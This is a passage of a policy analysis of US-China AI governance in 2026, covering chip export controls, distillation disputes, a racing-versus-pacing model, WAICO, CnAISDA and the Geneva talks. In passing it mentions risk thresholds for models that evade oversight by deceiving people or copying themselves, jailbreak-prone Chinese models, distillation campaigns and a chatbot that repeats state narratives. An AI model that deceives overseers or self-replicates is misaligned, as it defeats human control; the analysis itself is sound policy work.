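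The 16-fold figure already includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Washington has now restricted too. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Renting had let Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips without importing them. If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new chip curbs were one of several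 threats to the détente.

The dispute over distillation grew through the same year. In April the Foreign Ministry rejected American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", as Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of building it by distilling American models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that China's Commerce Ministry both denied that Chinese companies had done so and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation on an "industrial scale". The ministry replied the next day that Washington was pursuing a "computing power monopoly", according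 to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Some figures support the American complaint about distillation. ChinaTalk describes a campaign in which Alibaba allegedly exchanged 151 million messages with an American company's models, mostly to learn software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

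When Guo spoke on 14 September, Chinese officials had spent the week denying that their companies stole American abilities, and an American executive now wanted to slow AI down and keep China from catching up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier computing power. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the September talks. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after those talks that export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussions. The officials could then make progress on incidents, but they left the main Chinese objection to pacing unresolved.

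In the game, export controls can make China either less or more willing to slow down. If they reduce the value of mutual pacing to China from 3 to 1, China races against a pacing rival until p exceeds 9% instead of 7%. But a country short of chips also has less to gain from racing. If the controls also cut China's prize for racing alone from 10 to 6, the threshold falls to 5%. Supporters of the controls stress the smaller prize, while Beijing complains about the worse terms for mutual pacing. The New Indian Express reports that in the KU Leuven model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. That result supports showing Beijing evidence of the danger, though it depends on the model's assumptions about what chips make possible.

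### How much the slower side would lose

Bessent's argument also depends on the claim that the United States would lose badly if it slowed down alone, which ChinaTalk disputes. Chinese developers gain from American advances in many ways besides distillation. They buy training data more cheaply some months later, read about techniques that already work and hear about others through gossip. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would lose some of these benefits.

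If American companies waited an extra six months to release each new model, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead more. But each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of that power would shrink the lead less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own and stay ahead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had gone further, arguing that safety rules had so small an effect on the race that even its direction was uncertain.

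This means the game's payoff of 0 for pacing alone is too low for the leader. If the leader still gets 3, then at p = 6% and q = 8% it ends up with −3 by pacing while China races and −4 by racing too, so it should slow down whatever China does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to China, which has no lead to give up.

Amodei is less relaxed about a delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's argument also weakens as American companies protect their models better. China would then be further behind, which would give the United States more time, but an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

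### Whether "race" is the right word

Some Chinese scholars reject the description of AI development as a race. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues that talk of an "AI race" hides how interconnected AI development is, weakens the incentives for safety and deepens mistrust. Besides misuse by terrorists, she points to the danger that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This danger has little to do with who is ahead, since a government could suffer badly from its rival's accident even if neither had chosen to race.

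Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in the same collection, thinks that the more each side seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they share some guardrails. The race explanation describes the same problem, but Cai differs on the solution, which she thinks is reciprocity. She writes that China would share information about incidents and testing methods as an equal, but would not join a system of risk assessment that the United States had defined alone.

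Xiao's criticism applies most strongly to the choice the game gives China. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that Beijing is not racing to AGI, China's "racing" may be ordinary industrial policy. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts a lag of a year or two in models while it works on its chips and uses AI in factories and weapons. A government with that plan would value winning alone less than Trump or Bessent imagines, and might give up the attempt more readily.

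But rejecting the word "race" does not remove the incentives. Lee observes that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokehold over it. That is enough to make a government wary of restraint, even if it has no interest in building superintelligence first. If American officials believe they are in a race, they will act accordingly, and Chinese officials have to plan for that.

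### Companies, and speeds between racing and stopping

The game treats each country as one player, which leaves out competition among companies. In late November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic was presumably more worried about losing ground to Google and OpenAI in those six weeks than to any company in China.

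David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in September that they could slow down whenever they liked, since their companies set the pace. He wrote that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, and he suspected the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Anthropic's delay shows he was partly right, since a company can hold back for a few weeks without permission. Amodei's answer is that a voluntary delay does not bind other companies. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports.

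This matters for the comparison with China because a government can end a race among its own companies by passing a law, but no higher authority can end one between Washington and Beijing. In late September the White House settled for a voluntary pact of 308 words, under which the companies set up internal teams to monitor themselves, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. The administration cited the race with China as one reason for regulating so lightly, but domestic lobbying also played a part. People familiar with the discussions told Hindustan Times that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had spoken to Trump and stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap a stronger order on government review of AI models, and Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then got the president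 to sign a weaker one. A Chinese promise to slow down would not have removed these domestic objections.

The game also allows only two speeds. Bessent rejected a "pause", but most of the people he was answering want something milder. Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He suggests, among other things, waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. If China kept going at full speed, one such wait would use up two or three months of the US lead of about seven months. Repeating the wait with every generation of models could use up the whole lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down because they lacked newer models to learn from.

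AI development can proceed at many speeds, so each government can slow down a little, watch what the other does and adjust. Because neither side gains much by cheating on a small step, they need less trust to begin. Trump is willing to accept guardrails but not second place, which leaves room for such steps.

Holding talks does not slow either side down, so the race explains the refusal to slow down better than it explains the lack of meetings. American and Chinese companies were already competing when officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and they were competing harder when Trump and Xi reopened the dialogue two years later. Bessent said that America could not pause, and twelve days later, on 20 September 2026, he announced that the United States had proposed an incident channel.

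## China's own account: left out by the West, active elsewhere

Chinese officials reject the idea that China was ever absent from AI governance. They say it has worked on the issue for years in forums where every state has a seat, and that it objects to rules a few rich countries write for everyone else. When Xi announced WAICO in July 2026, he presented it as a response to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same audience in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

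Some Chinese commentators put the complaint more bluntly. According to Asia Times (2026), the columnist Chen Xia argued before the September talks with Washington that the Americans wanted global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, while China wanted only a fairer voice.

The records of who was invited to the main international meetings, and who signed their texts, support part of this complaint. But China also turned down several texts at meetings that were open to it.

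| Text | Date | Was the session open to China? | Did China sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and its annex on AI safety science | 21 May 2024 | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Declaration on military AI, Spain | Early 2026 | Yes | No, and neither did the United States |

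### The AI summits

Britain invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment.

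However, the hosts of the Bletchley summit and the next one, in Seoul, invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not to the smaller session for leaders, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. South Korea's presidential office confirmed the arrangement before the Seoul summit, as The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* reported.

Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit met on 21 May 2024, one week after American and Chinese officials held talks in Geneva. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the parties as the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and the European Union. The same 11 parties appear in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the international network of AI safety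 institutes. These government-backed institutes work to reduce AI risks, and the American and British ones test models for dangerous abilities.

This exclusion was real, and it kept China out of the technical cooperation that matters most for frontier risk. China's lack of an AI safety institute in May 2024 can't have been the reason, since France signed the statement and did not announce its own institute until January 2025.

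Chinese officials, academics and company representatives joined the discussions in person at the ministers' meeting the next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers agreed to work out shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose "severe risks", such as helping someone make or use biological or chemical weapons, or evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the agreement, but China did not. The British hosts said they looked forward to working further with China, but did not explain why it hadn't signed.

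The usual Chinese objection, that a few rich countries write such texts alone, fits this one poorly because Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed it. At least one Chinese company had also gone further than its government the day before, as one of 16 AI developers that promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models.

The later summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, are a weaker test of any government's interest in catastrophic risk because much of the attention had moved to other topics. Singer and colleagues found that when France and India announced their safety institutes shortly before the Paris meeting, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. In Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, made clear that winning the AI race came first and that he saw worries about safety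 as a hindrance. A year later, the American delegation in New Delhi promoted sales of American chips and models, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*. China used an official side event in Paris to launch CnAISDA, its counterpart to the safety institutes.

### Military AI and the United Nations

China has also declined to endorse rules on military AI. At a September 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, dozens of countries backed a blueprint for ethical use, but China refused. It also stayed out of a joint declaration at the next summit, in Spain in early 2026. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, sees a pattern in which Beijing calls for inclusive governance but hesitates to endorse commitments that others have drafted. The refusal in Seoul supports this reading better than the one in Spain, where the United States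 also stayed out of the declaration.

Wang also mentions that China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. This is less informative because fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean.

China's work at the UN is the best evidence for Beijing's account. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a "Group of Friends" on helping countries build their AI abilities. According to Basu, its members include 80 countries and UN bodies. The group holds seminars and other events.

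The UN has since created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras writes that the UN's efforts cannot produce binding rules and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

### From the 2023 initiative to WAICO

Xi announced China's first general proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. It covers much more than safety, and in it China insists that countries respect one another's sovereignty and obey local laws when they develop or supply AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang followed with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, with the UN as the "main channel" for governance. Li proposed WAICO at the same conference.

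Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members, a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the first 37 countries in WAICO. Sixteen are in Asia (SESEC counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India or any EU or G7 country. Only Indonesia and Kenya also signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

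According to Magliveras, WAICO's founding agreement gives it four purposes: to make AI available to all, expand cooperation openly and without discrimination, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with others that can supply it, train people, align national rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. None of the functions Magliveras lists would let it inspect a model or block a release.

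A council of all member states makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend. The council tries to reach consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the council agrees and the gift does not distort its aims.

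The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China was the first to do so, and its legislature voted for ratification on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Magliveras worries about the low threshold, because an organization with three active members would hardly be a world body. The other signatories may take years to ratify, and some may never do so.

It is also unclear how much WAICO will add to what China already does. Xi promised its partners AI training, new cooperation centers and an AI weather-warning system. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), thinks WAICO mostly puts one label on projects China was already running with individual countries (*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, CEIAS, 2026).

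### CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the closest thing China has to an AI safety institute. It debuted in Paris in February 2025, though some accounts date the launch to June. Its English name lists safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order and includes the term "research network".

"Network" is the better description because CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, a model that Canada, France and India had already adopted, whereas Britain and the United States set up new government offices for AI safety. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and searched hundreds of Chinese documents to trace its origins. In 2024, after Chinese panelists at a Beijing conference had spoken favorably of a national institute, several groups appeared to compete to become one. They set up organizations in Beijing and Shanghai, and more than one website claimed to represent a Chinese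 institute. With a coalition, the government did not have to choose among them.

Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. One of those groups, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle coordination, or may argue for industrial growth to balance the safety researchers.

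Several of the people behind CnAISDA have warned about catastrophic risk for years. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, does not appear on the association's website but wrote a newspaper article about its launch. Tsinghua University has most of the influence over CnAISDA, which uses the university's address and phone number.

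CnAISDA was built mainly to represent China abroad and to advise the government at home. In June 2025 it showed few signs of testing models itself, unlike the British and American institutes. Some of its members run such tests, including checks on whether a model will help a user make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's official standing is also unclear. Its leaders say the government supports them, and Singer and colleagues find this credible, but think the government mainly wanted to take part in international discussions, rather than acting out of concern about the risks.

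That motive complicates Beijing's claim to prefer forums open to every state. Only ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by the time of the Paris summit, and the Chinese government backed a body whose main job was to hold talks with the other institutes outside the UN. Beijing apparently wanted a place in this smaller group as well as in the open forums.

### How much of the absence this explains

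China was absent from the leaders' sessions and the founding of the institutes' network because it was excluded. It was free to take part in the ministers' session in Seoul and the two military summits, but it declined to sign, for reasons that may have been good or bad.

Exclusion also explains little about the gap in talks with the United States. South Korea and Britain could leave Chinese leaders out of a summit, but they could not stop Chinese and American officials from meeting. Resentment over Seoul might have made Beijing less willing to schedule a second round after Geneva, though there is no direct evidence of this.

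Since January 2025, the term "West" has also obscured an important difference between the United States and other Western governments. The Trump administration withdrew from several international bodies that deal with digital rights and cybersecurity, and reduced the State Department's cyber diplomacy. According to Basu, its AI plan treated international governance mainly as a place to counter Chinese influence. A Chinese official looking for an American partner in a multilateral forum would have had trouble finding one. WAICO, a Chinese forum, admits any state that applies and wins the council's approval, so Western governments now stay out by choice.

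It is unclear whether the forums Beijing prefers can deal with frontier risk. In Seoul, ministers named particular dangerous capabilities and promised to agree on thresholds. WAICO's agreement, by contrast, lists addressing AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" last among its four purposes, although Xi warned at its launch about the need to keep AI under human control. None of WAICO's three priorities, as SESEC describes them, involves testing frontier models. They are building up countries' AI capabilities, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN.

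WAICO's membership makes this difficult to change. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical abilities, so few could judge whether a frontier model is dangerous. For a government whose citizens can barely access AI, being left behind may also be a more pressing danger than losing control of a model it will never build. In CEIAS's collection, Blablová observes that WAICO treats safety itself largely as a matter of giving AI to countries that lack it.

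Broad forums can still be useful. Zeng warned the Security Council in a 2023 briefing that advanced AI might lead to human extinction, so the subject has at least been raised in the UN's most powerful body. Blablová adds that WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models, which many of its members are likely to use. Studies have found some Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones.

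In narrow forums such as the institutes' network, by contrast, the founders could discuss tests in detail, but they did so without China, one of the two countries that build most of the world's frontier models.

### The charge of state control

Many Western critics object more to what Beijing wants from its forums than to who sits in them. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to strengthen the state rather than protect individuals, and hopes to spread that view through the UN and WAICO. Michael Caster of the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19 expects the influence to come from routine work. He writes in the CEIAS collection that an organization that trains officials and sets standards gradually shapes what governments accept as good practice.

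China's own texts support some of this criticism. Wang finds that document after document emphasizes sovereignty and has the same omissions. The 2025 Action Plan, for example, calls for protecting privacy but does not address freedom of expression or access to information.

Political controls in Chinese models can also carry over into products built on them. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a chatbot in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Other developers have tried to remove such bias from DeepSeek's models, not always successfully.

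It is less certain that WAICO's members want this model of governance. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. Twenty-nine countries did two months later, so that claim is out of date. But Basu also observed that many governments accept Chinese technology and training and still value human-rights safeguards. Joining WAICO does not commit them to giving up those safeguards.

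The criticism matters less broadly for catastrophic risk. Governments that disagree about censorship can still warn each other about an AI-run cyberattack, which is the premise of the incident channel. But a system built only around states leaves little room for companies and independent researchers, who often know about a dangerous model first. It also gives democratic governments a reason to keep safety work within their own groups, which Beijing then sees as further exclusion.

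### The terms on which China says it would cooperate

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several alternatives that Chinese experts proposed in May 2026, of which Cai Cuihong's is the most systematic. She asks for reciprocity in exchanging information and sets two further conditions. First, cooperation should be limited to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. She warns against using "AI security" as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Second, a few technological powers should not run global governance among themselves, and the Global South must have a place in it.

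Some in Beijing put less weight on openness. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, the foreign-policy think tank, argued in the same month that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world toward effective governance. That is close to the two-power arrangement that other countries fear. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would combine leadership by the two powers with openness. He would start from the 2024 American-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons, then extend it to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into the UN.

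The most closely watched conditions came from the CCTV post on the coming talks with Washington, published around the start of September 2026. Its first principle was to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. Its second was that the United States must first show that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". The post singled out Anthropic and argued that, before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks, Washington should investigate its own companies, publish the purposes, scope and rules of what CCTV called the companies' "identification mechanisms", and subject them to third-party audits.

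The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition. Washington had forced Anthropic to take models off the market for weeks, while its rules for American models exempted Chinese open-weight ones. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. The think tank's view is a little generous, because it was unclear at the time of writing whether the federal government was investigating OpenAI. The federal rules for reviewing models were also still secret, so outsiders could not check how strictly they bound American companies.

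The first condition may be harder to meet, even though American officials could accept it in principle. Both governments would probably agree that a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon is a security threat. They are much less likely to agree about advanced chips, because Washington defends its export controls on security grounds while Beijing sees them as containment.

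## The view that Beijing uses safety talks to win concessions

Some American officials who worked on the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, concluded that the Chinese had really come to discuss export controls. They believe Beijing treats safety talks as a chance to loosen those controls, learn about American systems or gain standing as an equal power, and would not keep a promise that put it at any disadvantage.

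### The skeptics' case

Chris McGuire gives the fullest version of this view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and previously worked on arms control with Russia. McGuire accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that they will eventually have to cooperate to deal with this danger. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States. As long as they believe they can catch up, he expects them to refuse any limit that would slow them down and to use talks to get technology. He also thinks that nobody could verify an agreement and that China would probably break it.

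McGuire draws on China's attitude to arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The Americans and Soviets signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but China has never had a comparable scare.

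Other Americans point to more recent bargains. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing argues that it is behind and gets easier terms, as Washington now believes happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Even Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, who favor talks, concede in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that China complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity deal. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that an AI dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft.

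In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Andrew Harding (2026) sees growing evidence that China is not keeping the trade promises it made at the May 2026 summit. He cites soybeans as an example, but it is a weak one because Chinese purchases had picked up shortly before he wrote. He advises American officials to distrust any AI guardrail they cannot verify or enforce.

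### The Geneva meeting

In November 2023, at Woodside in California, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that the technology required some cooperation. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process.

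The delegations met on 14 May 2024 in a Geneva hotel. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, according to the ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs translated. The Communist Party's foreign affairs office also sent people.

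American officials wanted to compare how the two countries define "risk" and "safety" and to exchange views on technical dangers. They planned no deliverables and expected no joint statement, according to Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024). They also stressed beforehand that Washington's policies were not negotiable, as TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported.

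Scott Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to the controls.

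Beijing may have chosen its delegates for reasons other than winning concessions. If it wanted the talks mainly to steady the wider relationship, as Geopolitechs infers, it would send the people who manage relations with the United States, and they would raise their biggest grievance. Its earlier climate talks with Washington had served a similar purpose. The contrast between American experts and Chinese diplomats is also somewhat overstated, because China's delegation included people from its technical agencies and both leaders of the American team held policy posts.

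Each government included a complaint in its public summary of the talks, according to Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024). The Americans said they had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but did not explain what they meant. The Chinese said they had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. The Chinese government's English-language account, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), used the harsher phrase "restrictions and repression".

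McGuire and the four attendees say the Chinese side complained about export controls, but they do not describe an offer to do more on safety if Washington relaxed them. Their accounts of the Geneva talks therefore support the claim that Beijing cared more about chips than about runaway AI, but are weaker evidence that it was trying to trade cooperation on safety for concessions.

### Why no second meeting followed

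Sullivan (2026) has since judged the Geneva talks less harshly, writing in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that they produced no significant results but that the two governments did identify areas of risk that needed more work. The two sides did not meet again to do that work in Biden's remaining eight months in office.

A week after the meeting, Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a Singapore research school, warned in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that export controls would overshadow any further talks and that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a more hands-off view of AI and did not seem interested.

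A commentary in Townhall (2026) argues instead that the Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage". But Washington already had chip controls in 2024, and the Chinese delegation clearly felt them. If that kind of leverage were enough, the meeting should have gone better.

The skeptics' theory explains what Chinese officials said in Geneva better than it explains the absence of talks after January 2025. A government that uses safety talks to win concessions should want to hold them, and McGuire himself writes that Beijing has long sought an AI dialogue. Stokes and Remler report that China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and nothing followed.

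### The statement on nuclear weapons

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording appears in both the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Only the White House readout adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner.

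Negotiators needed more than a year to agree on the nuclear sentence, according to Sullivan. Chinese officials are wary of any American proposal to reduce risks, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. China risked exposing a disagreement with Russia by accepting the sentence.

The sentence binds neither country, and it leaves open what counts as autonomy, as the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* points out. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* discusses the growing use of AI in the systems that support such decisions, including early warning. A president could order a strike because an AI system had raised a false alarm and still meet the requirement of human control.

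Neither side had to change its policy to make the statement. The United States had already committed itself to human control over nuclear weapons use without asking for anything in return, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The Trump administration reaffirmed that policy in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the statement as two parallel declarations. Each government thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and the negotiations were about when and where to announce it.

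McGuire calls the statement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. He has a point, since China gave up very little by making this promise, and that does not indicate whether it would keep one that required a major sacrifice.

Neither government reported any concession on chips in Lima, although the skeptics also claim that Beijing comes to talks to get something. Biden told Xi that the United States would keep taking the steps it thought necessary to stop others from using its technology against it, and Xi objected to countries using national security as a "pretext" to contain others. They still agreed about nuclear weapons, so Beijing does not always make such agreements depend on settling disputes over technology controls.

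### Chips for safety

Skeptics worry most about a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures in return. Beijing might ask, for example, for Nvidia's B30A, which is more advanced than the H200 chips that Washington agreed in January 2026 to sell in limited numbers. In exchange, it might promise to make its companies test whether each new model could help users develop biological weapons.

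The bargain has a few defenders. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

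Singer brings American and Chinese experts together in Track 2 talks and wants the governments to talk too, but he writes that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety, as it did in 2024. His colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan (2026), argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that such a trade would fail. Sheehan reasons that nobody yet knows how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so progress depends on people who want to solve the problem, and a government that does the work as a "half-hearted concession" will do it badly. He says the Americans should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to talk about.

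Under this bargain, Washington also could not take chips back once Chinese companies had installed them, but China would have to keep its promise for years. American officials would struggle to check that it did. Rewarding safety measures would also give Beijing a reason to withhold measures it might otherwise have adopted for its own protection.

It is unclear how much Beijing would concede for the chips, since it was rationing imports of the H200 in early 2026. The American rules of January 2026 require the chips to pass through the United States for testing. According to Fudan University, this has heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

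McGuire proposes limiting talks to safety and making controls much tighter, rather than trading one for the other. He thinks this could extend the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would keep an agreement because they expected the Americans to catch any cheating. Paul Triolo, criticizing a similar plan from Anthropic, argued that publicly calling Chinese progress illicit would make technical talks harder. McGuire's plan also depends on Beijing complying when the gap widens, but Beijing could instead refuse to talk at all.

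### Crisis lines that went unanswered

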